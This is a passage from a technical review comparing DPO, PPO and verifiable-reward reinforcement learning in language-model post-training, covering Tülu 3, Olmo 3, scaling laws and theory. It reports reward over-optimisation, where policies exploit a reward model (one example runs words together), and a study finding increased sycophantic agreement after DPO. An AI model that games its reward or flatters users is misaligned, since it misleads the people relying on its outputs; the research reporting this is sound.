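Lambert and colleagues chose DPO over PPO for learning from preferences, but they used PPO in a stage they added after DPO, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In this stage, a program replaces the reward model. It gives a response 10 points if the answer is correct and none otherwise, and the usual KL penalty applies. The roughly 30,000 prompts covered school maths, competition maths and instructions with checkable constraints.

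This stage does a different job from preference training. A program can check a sum or a word count, but it cannot determine which of two apologies sounds more sincere. These are the scores after each stage:

| Model size | Five benchmarks: SFT | DPO | RLVR | MATH: SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 64.9 | 68.3 | 68.8 | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 70 billion | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
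| 405 billion | 82.8 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

The five benchmarks, which include MATH, cover knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and instruction following. Two of the benchmarks used different prompts for the largest model.

DPO raised MATH scores by 10.5 and 8.6 points on the smaller models but lowered the score by 3.5 points on the largest. MATH has 5,000 problems, so the drop is more than three standard errors if the two results are independent. The preference data also differed between sizes, so model size may not be the cause of the reversal.

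On the five-benchmark average, the gain from DPO shrinks as model size increases, while the gain from RLVR is largest at 405 billion parameters. These results do not show that reinforcement learning overtakes DPO at scale. During RLVR, the 405-billion model trained only on MATH prompts, and its improvement on MATH accounts for its entire average gain. The 70-billion model had a very low learning rate and hardly changed from its DPO starting point. The average also excludes AlpacaEval 2, where DPO raised the largest model's score from 30.4% to 49.8% and RLVR added only 1.6 points.

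The final RLVR run on the 405-billion-parameter model took 46 hours on 256 GPUs, or about 11,800 GPU-hours. To save resources, the team used a value network with only 8 billion parameters. PPO was therefore feasible even at this size. DPO's efficiency mattered more during development, when the team was testing many preference datasets, because PPO would have needed a new reward model and a longer run for each.

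When Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's scores to the checkable reward, results were noisier and the model did worse on GSM8K.

DPO also helped prepare models for reinforcement learning. When PPO started from a weaker SFT model instead of the DPO model, it reached the same reward on the training problems, but it moved further from its starting point and usually did worse on the test. The Tülu 3 team also tried online DPO on maths problems, but it barely raised GSM8K scores and lowered MATH scores. A reward model labelled the responses in that experiment, whereas a program checked the answers in the later experiments where online DPO matched GRPO on maths. The labelling may explain why the results differed, although the team did not pursue the method far.

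### Olmo 3: DPO without human preferences

Olmo 3, a later family of Allen Institute models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, goes through the same three stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a new reason for using DPO on models that reason at length before answering. Further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made the team's model worse. But DPO improved it when they used those same responses as the chosen ones and responses from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model, as the rejected ones.

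They call this *delta learning*, because the model learns from the difference in quality between two responses. The method assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so no person or judge compares the responses. They therefore use DPO to teach reasoning, whereas most other developers of open reasoning models had skipped preference training.

| Benchmark | 7B: SFT | DPO | RL | 32B: SFT | DPO | RL |
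|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |

At both sizes, DPO improved maths, code and chat but lowered IFEval scores, and reinforcement learning then raised IFEval well above its starting point. Meta, by contrast, had specifically named IFEval as a strength of DPO over PPO. The difference may come from the reward, because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used programs that checked constraints like those in the benchmark. A general reward model might easily fail to penalize a missing keyword in an otherwise good answer.

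Reinforcement learning slightly improved chat performance at 7 billion parameters but reduced it at 32 billion. When Ettinger and colleagues trained the larger model for another three weeks, its IFEval score rose to 93.8, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 69.1, the same as before DPO, so a later stage can undo the gains from preference training.

Those three weeks of extra reinforcement learning took about 113,000 GPU-hours on 224 GPUs. That is roughly 100 times the compute of a DPO run on the same model, which took at most 18 hours on 64 GPUs. Much of the compute went to generating responses, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the team used 20 machines to generate them and 8 to train. Developers will evidently use this much compute for reinforcement learning when the gains are large enough.

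Reinforcement learning after DPO does not necessarily undo DPO's side effects either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often models agree with what a user has said. In Olmo 3 7B, the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more of this agreement than training on pairs judged by a GPT model, so the data were at least partly responsible.

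### One stage or a rival

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use DPO before reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so the two methods are no longer alternatives. But many requests have no checkable answer, and for these developers still have to choose between DPO and reinforcement learning with a learned reward model. The developers of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, chose the reward model because it scores the policy's own responses instead of a fixed dataset. Nvidia also trained its Nemotron-Cascade models with a learned reward model.

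Even Olmo 3 does not separate the two jobs completely, because about a fifth of the prompts in its reinforcement-learning stage are general chat, and another language model scores those responses. In this stage, a modified GRPO with no KL penalty replaces PPO.

The number of models trained with DPO overstates the evidence for it, because developers copy one another. Tülu 2 used Zephyr's settings, and the institute that developed Tülu 2 kept DPO in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, also follows the Tülu 3 recipe. Developers also reuse recipes from smaller models on larger ones. Ettinger and colleagues developed theirs at 7 billion parameters or below and then quickly applied it at 32 billion. The larger model's good results show that the recipe worked at that size, but not that it was the best one available.

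Software also limits the choice. In 2024 Lambert wrote in Interconnects that some prominent people in the field considered the open-source tools for large-scale reinforcement learning from human feedback largely broken. A team with such tools might sensibly choose DPO even if a well-built PPO system would produce a better model. Outsiders seldom learn about such trade-offs because developers rarely publish failed runs. *Tülu 3* is unusual because it includes a section on methods that did not help.

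Companies that keep their models closed disclose even less. According to Interconnects, when Tülu 2 came out, Lambert knew of no commercial model trained with DPO and had heard of at least one company that tried and rejected it. The private claims from industry that PPO beats DPO by more than 5% contradict Meta's statement that DPO did better, and neither side has published the scores.

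## Comparing training curves instead of single scores

Most comparisons give each method one score, measured when training stopped, but the stopping point can affect the score more than the choice of method does. In the Tülu 3 experiments, length-normalised DPO scored higher after one pass over the data than after three, and the difference was more than twice its lead over PPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports that the ranking reverses between 3 and 7 billion parameters, but it also tests only one training length.

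A single score can mislead because a model may get better and then worse during training, so the final model is not the best one. It can also mislead when one method improves quickly and levels off, and a slower one eventually passes it.

### Over-optimising a reward model

During PPO, the reward model's scores can keep rising after the responses start to get worse. This is *reward over-optimisation*, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The small Reddit policies that ran words together were an extreme example.

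Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people, much as Tang and colleagues later did. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the OpenAI team used about 90,000 of these pairs to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score for the policy.

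They found that the gold score depended on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For PPO and for best-of-n sampling, the formulas were

PPO: gold reward = d × (a − b log d)

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. (The paper uses α and β, but this β is not the strength of the KL penalty.) The first constant sets how fast quality rises, and the second sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down.

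PPO's gold reward peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the reward peaks at 1.36, when the KL divergence is about 7.4, and falls back to zero at a divergence of about 55. If b is 0.4 instead, the reward peaks at 1.79, when the divergence is about 20. Both curves give a gold reward of exactly 1 at a divergence of 1, so a comparison there would find no difference between them.

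Larger proxies had a smaller b and almost the same a, so PPO could train for longer with them and reach a higher peak. Policy size mattered much less. With the same proxy, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one gained less because it started from better responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

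Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, though the team warns that this result may depend on their settings.

PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling both to improve and to over-optimise, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to measure how much optimisation different methods have done. At any one divergence, one method might be near its peak and another well short of it. Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline training is less exposed to this problem because it covered a range of divergences.

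The best stopping point also depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

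Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests letting the KL divergence grow in proportion to log M. A divergence that is safe with a large dataset could therefore be too high with a small one, and two methods that drift at different rates could swap ranks when the dataset changes. But Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train any policies, so PPO and DPO might not follow the same rule.

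### Direct methods also get worse

DPO policies over-optimise too, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation pairs. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss falls to zero once the margin between the two responses is large enough. They tried seven values of β for each method and measured win rates several times during a single pass over the data.

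With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When β was low, most runs did best within the first quarter of the pass and then got worse. A researcher who tested only the finished models would have underrated these runs. IPO drifted less than the others at the same β and was less prone to over-optimisation, so its rank against DPO could depend on both β and the stopping point.

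The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, did worst. At the same β, it moved much further from its starting point than the larger models and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least affected, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Each win rate came from only 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points, so any single dip could be chance. But the same pattern appeared across three losses and many values of β, which is less likely to be chance.

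This seems to contradict the OpenAI finding that policy size hardly affects over-optimisation. The likely explanation is that a DPO policy also serves as its own reward model, so enlarging it is like enlarging both the policy and the reward model. Larger reward models delayed over-optimisation in the OpenAI experiments. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Differences like these could produce a misleading trend with model size. Suppose a researcher compares DPO and PPO at 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, each after one pass through the data and with the same β. DPO might be far past its peak at the smaller size and close to it at the larger one. It would then appear to gain on PPO as models grow, but stopping the smaller DPO run earlier might have removed most of that gain.

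Rafailov and colleagues found that the PPO formula also described direct methods when they replaced the gold reward with GPT-4 win rates. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but are not enough to choose between these two formulas. The PPO formula also eventually falls below zero, which a win rate cannot do.

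They also looked at why small models degrade so quickly, and found that response length explained more of the variation in log-ratios for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger models. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features such as length, which may be poor guides to quality in unfamiliar responses.

Within a given model size, accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate poorly, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments, and so did the loss. Developers therefore have to generate responses during training and judge them to know when to stop.

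*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) later found that when β was 0.01, most existing direct methods also over-optimised, including some designed to prevent it.

### Comparing whole curves

Over-optimisation has hurt PPO in one comparison with DPO and DPO in another. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO did worse than DPO because it severely over-optimised its reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested both methods on summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and DPO got worse with longer training. The researchers stopped its runs after 100,000 samples. PPO trained for longer but stopped improving, while a version that retrained the reward model during training improved further.

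One remedy is to train each method with several values of β and plot performance against KL divergence. The curves show the best performance each method can reach at a given distance from the reference model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) did this for several versions of DPO. Versions that updated the reference model during training, as the Tsinghua team had done with PPO, had higher KL divergence. At the same divergence, they performed worse than the paper's own method, which adjusts the KL penalty for each preference pair.

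Plots of reward against KL compare methods fairly only if they measure every method's distance in the same way. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) plots reward against KL for several online methods, but it uses a different measure for its own method, which penalises distance from both the starting policy and the current one. Part of that method's advantage could come from the choice of measure.

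### A ceiling and a speed

Developers with a fixed budget also need to know how performance grows with compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question. Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with checkable answers, using variants of GRPO. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps and fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

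R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid and B describe how quickly the pass rate rises toward A. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, since the denominator equals 2 when C = C_mid, and B controls how steep the curve is.

The team's final recipe, ScaleRL, followed its curve closely. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a 100,000-hour run predicted the rest. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, a fit to 16,000 hours predicted performance up to 45,000. The predictions depended heavily on the curve's shape. A power law fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the 100,000-hour run predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, whereas the sigmoid predicted 64.5%, close to where the run levelled off.

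These predictions worked only for recipes that stayed stable. A standard GRPO recipe broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many of its answers hit the length limit. A curve that always rises cannot predict such a collapse. The same limitation would matter in preference training, where over-optimisation makes quality fall.

Some settings that looked best early on fell behind later. These are the fitted values for three versions of ScaleRL:

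| Version | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Larger batch (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |

The larger batch and the longer answers each needed more than four times the compute to get halfway to their ceilings, but each had a higher ceiling. Three repeated runs of the standard version suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 on the ceiling. The 0.035 difference in ceilings is larger than that, though it could vanish if both estimates were off by 0.02 in opposite directions. On a separate benchmark, however, the larger batch was ahead at every stage, so the curves did not cross.

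Khatri and colleagues also compared popular recipes and concluded that a method that looks better on a small budget can be worse on a large one. CISPO and GSPO both had much higher ceilings than DAPO, a version of GRPO with different clipping limits, even though CISPO's run failed in the OXRL study. But in the finished ScaleRL recipe, DAPO's loss reached about the same ceiling as CISPO's, only more slowly. DAPO's ceiling also changed with its clipping limit. A ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe, including its settings, and not just on the loss function.

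### Two invented curves that cross

An invented example shows how a ranking can flip with compute alone. Two methods start from the same model, with a pass rate of 30%, and both have B = 1. The quick method has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow method has a ceiling of 70% and a C_mid of 3,000. With B = 1, the formula simplifies to

quick: R(C) = 0.30 + 0.30 × C / (C + 1,000)

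slow: R(C) = 0.30 + 0.40 × C / (C + 3,000)

The curves cross where the two gains are equal. Dividing both gains by C gives 0.30 / (C + 1,000) = 0.40 / (C + 3,000), so 0.30C + 900 = 0.40C + 400, and C = 5,000.

| GPU-hours | Quick method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| 2,000 | 50.0% | 46.0% |
| 5,000 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 20,000 | 58.6% | 64.8% |

A researcher who stopped at 2,000 hours would choose the quick method, while one who could run for 20,000 would choose the slow one, and each would be right for the hours they had. Model size and data are the same throughout, so neither explains the reversal. But if one laboratory ran the short comparison on a small model and another ran the long one on a large model, the reversal would look like an effect of model size.

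Curves fitted to the first 2,000 hours might predict the reversal, but the slow method would not yet have reached its halfway point, so its ceiling would be hard to estimate. Small errors in the ceilings would also change the predicted crossing point a lot. If the true ceilings were 62% and 68%, each two points from the values above, the curves would cross at about 9,700 hours instead of 5,000. With ceilings of 58% and 72%, they would cross at 3,000 hours.

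### From smaller models to larger ones

Khatri and colleagues fitted each curve to one model and left laws across model size to future work. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tackled that problem directly. They used GRPO to train Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths, and fitted

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

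L is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, N is its size and C is training compute. The slope k measures how efficiently the model learns. If k were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut the error rate by about 21%. k rises with model size but levels off towards K_max, and most of the increase occurred by 32 billion parameters.

Tan and colleagues accurately predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model using only the models up to 32 billion parameters. The same equations fitted Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. This is much better evidence about scale than a comparison at two or three sizes. However, the law has no formula for E(N), which sets the height of each model's curve, so the slope alone is not enough to predict a model's score.

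Curves for different model sizes also crossed. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at first because its smaller size allowed more updates.

The equation also implies that every model's error rate would fall to zero with enough training, which conflicts with the ceilings that Khatri and colleagues found. Which shape fits better may depend on the training data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then extended both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. In the run on maths alone, performance kept rising in proportion to log compute. In the run on maths and code, it levelled off as a sigmoid predicted. Both shapes fitted about equally well up to step 200, so the early data could not show which was right.

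*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) combined pretraining and reinforcement learning in one law. To test it, the researchers left out each of four model sizes in turn, from 20 to 680 million parameters, and predicted the missing results. They also predicted results at two other sizes with low error. They then extended the law to 1 and 2 billion parameters, but warned that the errors there should be at least as large as those for the held-out 680-million-parameter model.

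A scaling law that predicts well overall can still miss local changes. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied agents in two video games and predicted their performance at up to 100 times more compute. The predictions worked when they rated agents by how often each agent outscored the others, but not when they used the average score. In one game, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and they argue against expecting scaling laws in every reinforcement-learning environment.

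None of this work fits curves for both DPO and PPO. The language-model studies mostly use GRPO or related methods on problems with checkable answers, rather than training against a learned reward model. Standard DPO would also need a different kind of curve, because more compute means more passes over the same preference pairs, and the model's win rate can fall before the first pass ends.

The closest 2026 study of a direct method is *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, which measures how well a learning rate and β chosen together on one model carry over to other model sizes and preference datasets. It also examines whether a developer can identify good settings on a larger model before training finishes. That could make future comparisons fairer to DPO, but the study keeps the DPO loss fixed and does not rank DPO against other methods.

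## Why theory expects the winner to depend on model and data

Training curves can show that two methods swap ranks as compute grows, but not why. In theory, DPO and PPO reach the same policy if data are unlimited, optimisation is exact, and the policy and reward model can represent what they have to learn. When these conditions don't hold, one method can outperform the other, though they may still tie. Four theoretical papers work out when each method should win.

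The papers compare DPO with fitting a reward model and then optimising the policy against it, which this section calls *two-stage training*. PPO is the usual algorithm for the second stage, but the main theorems assume that this stage finds the best policy exactly, so they don't account for the implementation details that put two PPO results ten points apart on Reddit summaries.

### Coverage of the possible responses

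Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the preference data. They then ask how far a trained policy could stray from those responses. Their measure is the *coverage coefficient*, the largest value of

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

over all prompts, all responses and a chosen set of policies. A coefficient of 5 means that none of those policies makes any response more than five times as probable as the reference model does. *Global* coverage considers every possible policy. *Local* coverage considers only policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

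Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. A policy that always gives the third response makes it 1,000 times as probable, so the global coefficient is 1,000. That policy's KL divergence from the reference model is log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the divergence is limited to 1, a policy can give the third response at most about 22% of the time, so the local coefficient is about 221. With a limit of 0.1, the local coefficient is about 37.

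Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's own responses. For DPO, the learned reward is the one implied by the policy's log-ratios. Song and colleagues prove that each method falls short of the best possible value of the shared objective by at most a constant times

DPO: C_global × √ε

two-stage training: C_local × √ε

The second bound is never worse than the first, because the local coefficient cannot exceed the global one. The second bound requires the reward model's scores to stay between −R and R, which keeps the policy's KL divergence below 2R/β. Developers often enforce this limit by clipping or normalising the scores, but DPO's implied reward has no natural limit.

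A tiny error in DPO's implied reward can then cause a large shift in probability. Suppose β is 0.1 and the implied reward is 0.01 too low for every response that the data cover. The error cancels within each pair, so the DPO loss is unchanged. But each covered response now has only e^(−0.01/0.1) ≈ 0.905 times its ideal probability, and the remaining 9.5% can go to a response that the reference model almost never produces. This is a stronger argument than the Tsinghua group's three-response counterexample, because the learned reward is nearly right wherever there are data.

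In two-stage training with R = 1 and the same β, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most e²⁰, or about 500 million. A 100-token response could easily start with a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which would stay below 10⁻²¹ after training.

The bounds are too loose to predict win rates. With these values of R and β, the KL limit is 20. A limit of 6.9 is enough to include every policy in the three-response example, so the local and global coefficients are equal there. If the rarest response has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the global coefficient is 10³⁰ and the local one is still about 3 × 10²⁹. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can allow an exponentially large ratio.

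Measuring coverage by whole responses is also pessimistic, because models generalise to responses they haven't seen. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, the preference pairs included only the first 50 responses. DPO and two-stage training both learned to favour the best response, even though it was not among those 50. When the policy had to learn about each response separately, DPO raised the probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality.

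The coverage account predicts that two-stage training will have its largest advantage when the preference data are narrow. Model size does not appear in the bounds, but it could matter indirectly if a larger SFT model already gives good responses more probability.

To test the theory, Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO and computed it on new responses from the policy. They call the method HyPO (hybrid preference optimization). The new responses need no labels, so HyPO still has no reward model. These are the results on Reddit summaries:

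| Pythia policy | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO's KL divergence | HyPO's KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference model and won more often, as the theory predicts. But in *REBEL*, whose set-up Song and colleagues mostly followed, PPO scored 51.7% and 67.4% at these sizes. Ordinary DPO scored 53.7% in *REBEL* at 2.8 billion parameters, more than HyPO, so a weak DPO baseline may account for some of HyPO's gain at that size. Song and colleagues conclude that coverage may not fully explain the benefit of online training, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

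### How much data each method needs

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study a simpler world in which a response's reward is a weighted sum of d_R features. The policy's log-probabilities, before normalisation, are a weighted sum of d_P features. With n preference pairs, the reward lost to estimation error grows in proportion to

two-stage training: √(d_R / n)

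DPO: d_P / (βn)

So the error in two-stage training depends on how complicated the reward is, and DPO's on how complicated the policy is. With 100 features each, β = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the formulas give:

| Preference pairs | Two-stage training | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Here the ranking reverses with the amount of data alone, but only if β stays fixed. The KL penalty also lowers reward, roughly in proportion to β, and the table omits this loss. Two-stage training can reduce the loss by setting β close to zero, but if DPO does the same, its estimation error grows sharply. DPO's best compromise is a β proportional to √(d_P / n), which makes its total error proportional to the same quantity. With equally many features, the two methods then improve at the same rate, so neither overtakes the other as data accumulate.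 An experiment that uses one β for every dataset size could therefore find a reversal that would disappear if β were tuned for each size.

If the policy needs four times as many features as the reward, DPO's error after tuning is about twice as large. Enlarging the policy but not the reward model should therefore favour two-stage training. Nika and colleagues expect the difference to be greatest in multi-step tasks, where a simple goal can require a complicated policy.

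This is hard to apply to real models because a feature count is not a parameter count, and networks with billions of parameters learn useful behaviour from a few thousand pairs. The paper contains no experiments and calls for large-scale tests.

Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that no weighted sum of the features can match. Two-stage training then has an error that more data can't remove. DPO can avoid this error by lowering β as the data grow, as long as the policy can still represent the optimum. This is one of several cases in which the winner depends on whether the reward model or the policy is too limited.

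### When a model cannot represent its target

Shi and colleagues work through these cases systematically. They assume unlimited preference data and exact optimisation to isolate the effect of limited models. They judge each policy by the shared objective, including the KL penalty.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tie |
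| Yes | No | Two-stage training wins or ties, even against online DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO wins or ties |
| No | No, and both models can express the same rewards | Tie, but online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one model can express more rewards than the other | Either can win |

An example from the paper shows how DPO loses in the second case. Responses A and B each have a reward of 1, and response C has a reward of 0. The reference model gives all three equal probabilities. The policy has only one adjustable number, s, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^s, e^(−s) and 1, so it can favour A or B, but not both.

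People prefer A to C and B to C equally strongly, so the first preference pushes s up and the second pushes it down by the same amount. Comparisons of A with B come out even, which pulls s towards zero. DPO therefore ends at s = 0 and still gives the bad response, C, a third of the time. Two-stage training first learns the three rewards, then searches for the best available policy. At s = 3, the policy gives A about 95% of the time and C about 5%. With β = 0.1, it scores about 0.86 after the KL penalty, compared with 0.67 for DPO's policy.

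If the reward model has this limitation instead, the result reverses. Trained on the same three comparisons, it gives every response the same score, so the second stage does not change the policy. DPO, with an unrestricted policy, learns to produce A and B about half the time each.

The table implies that model size alone can reverse the ranking. Suppose a developer keeps the same mediocre reward model while training larger and larger policies. PPO may win while the policy is the main limitation. Once the policy can represent the optimum but the reward model still cannot represent the true reward, DPO should win. Enlarging only the reward model would shift the ranking toward PPO, and if both models become good enough, the methods should tie.

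Shi and colleagues argue that the policy usually has the harder job. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token in the light of everything that might follow. Suppose a two-word reply earns a reward of 1 if its second word is "yes" and 0 otherwise. The first word does not affect the reward at all. But if the reference model follows "Well" with "yes" 90% of the time and "Hmm" with "yes" 10% of the time, the optimal policy must favour "Well". With β = 1, it multiplies the odds of "Well" against "Hmm" by

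(0.9e + 0.1) / (0.1e + 0.9) ≈ 2.2

The policy has to learn the reference model's behavior as well as the reward. This may be why a small reward model can be used to train a much larger policy.

The extra complexity can also make DPO need more data. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task with d features, of which only k affect the first token's reward. They prove that with n samples, a reward model's squared error can fall as fast as k log d / n, while DPO's cannot fall faster than d / n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 345, so the reward model needs roughly a third as much data as DPO, ignoring constants.

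But the method that achieves this has to search through subsets of features, which is impractical when there are many features. A practical alternative has a guarantee of only √(k log d / n). The lower limit on DPO's error holds when n is at least about d², and at that size the practical method's guarantee is weaker than DPO's. The proof therefore does not establish an advantage for reward models as developers normally train them.

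Shi and colleagues tested the main cases on SafeRLHF with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters). They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As predicted, two-stage training beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and lost when only the reward model was weak. It also lost when both were weak, which they attribute to a particularly poor reward model. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, the advantage of reward models over DPO's implied rewards was clearer with fewer pairs. Freezing layers limits a model differently from making it smaller, so these results are better evidence for the logic of the table than for any forecast about scale.

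They also cite earlier studies in support, but one citation is doubtful. They blame a weak reward model for PPO's loss to DPO on film reviews in the original DPO paper, but PPO also lost in that experiment when it trained on the true reward.

### When judging is easier than writing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine why two-stage training usually beats direct training in practice. The reward model contains only information about human preferences that is already in the preference pairs, and sampling new responses adds none. They prove that if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, both methods lead to the same policy, whatever the number of pairs or their coverage.

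Their explanation is that a good reward model is often simpler than a good policy. For example, to check a route through a maze, you only have to confirm that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find one you have to know which way to turn at every point. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the first stage of two-stage training is likely to find a simple reward model. The second stage then has to search only the subset of policies that are optimal for simple reward models, Π(R_simple), while direct training searches the whole set of policies, Π.

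Swamy and colleagues tested this with Pythia models on Reddit summaries, using the DPO loss for both methods. In two-stage training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. Two-stage training outperformed offline DPO, although the reward model started from the same SFT model and was trained on the same pairs as offline DPO. It also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human preferences.

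The researchers then tried to rule out other explanations. Almost tripling the number of prompts made little difference, so the benefit did not come simply from more training examples. Two-stage training also improved the DPO policy when all the preference data came from the SFT model, so the reward model did not need a wide variety of responses. Reward models ordered held-out pairs more accurately than DPO policies did, although earlier experiments on the same task gave mixed results.

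If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks:

- In the first, summaries had only two words, so there was little to plan. Two-stage training improved the offline DPO policy's win rate by about one point at most.
- In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary appears in the model's summary in the same order. A judge would have to know the human summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. Two-stage training brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

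Both results fit the explanation, but other accounts also predict them. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the reference model covers them much better, and Song and colleagues' theory would also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model has no access to the human summary of a new post, so it scores summaries inaccurately. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, a poor reward model removes the advantage of two-stage training.

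Another experiment supports the idea that summaries are easy to judge. It used reward models of different sizes to select the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. Larger reward models have helped more on harder tasks such as competition mathematics.

### Shared predictions and open conflicts

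With enough preference data, a policy trained directly on that data should learn whatever it could have learned from a reward model. Swamy and colleagues therefore expect the advantage of two-stage training to vanish as data grows, and Shi and colleagues' sparse-reward result suggests the same. On Reddit summaries, however, the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points when Swamy and colleagues varied the share of preference data used. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for the gap to close, which may be true but makes the prediction hard to refute.

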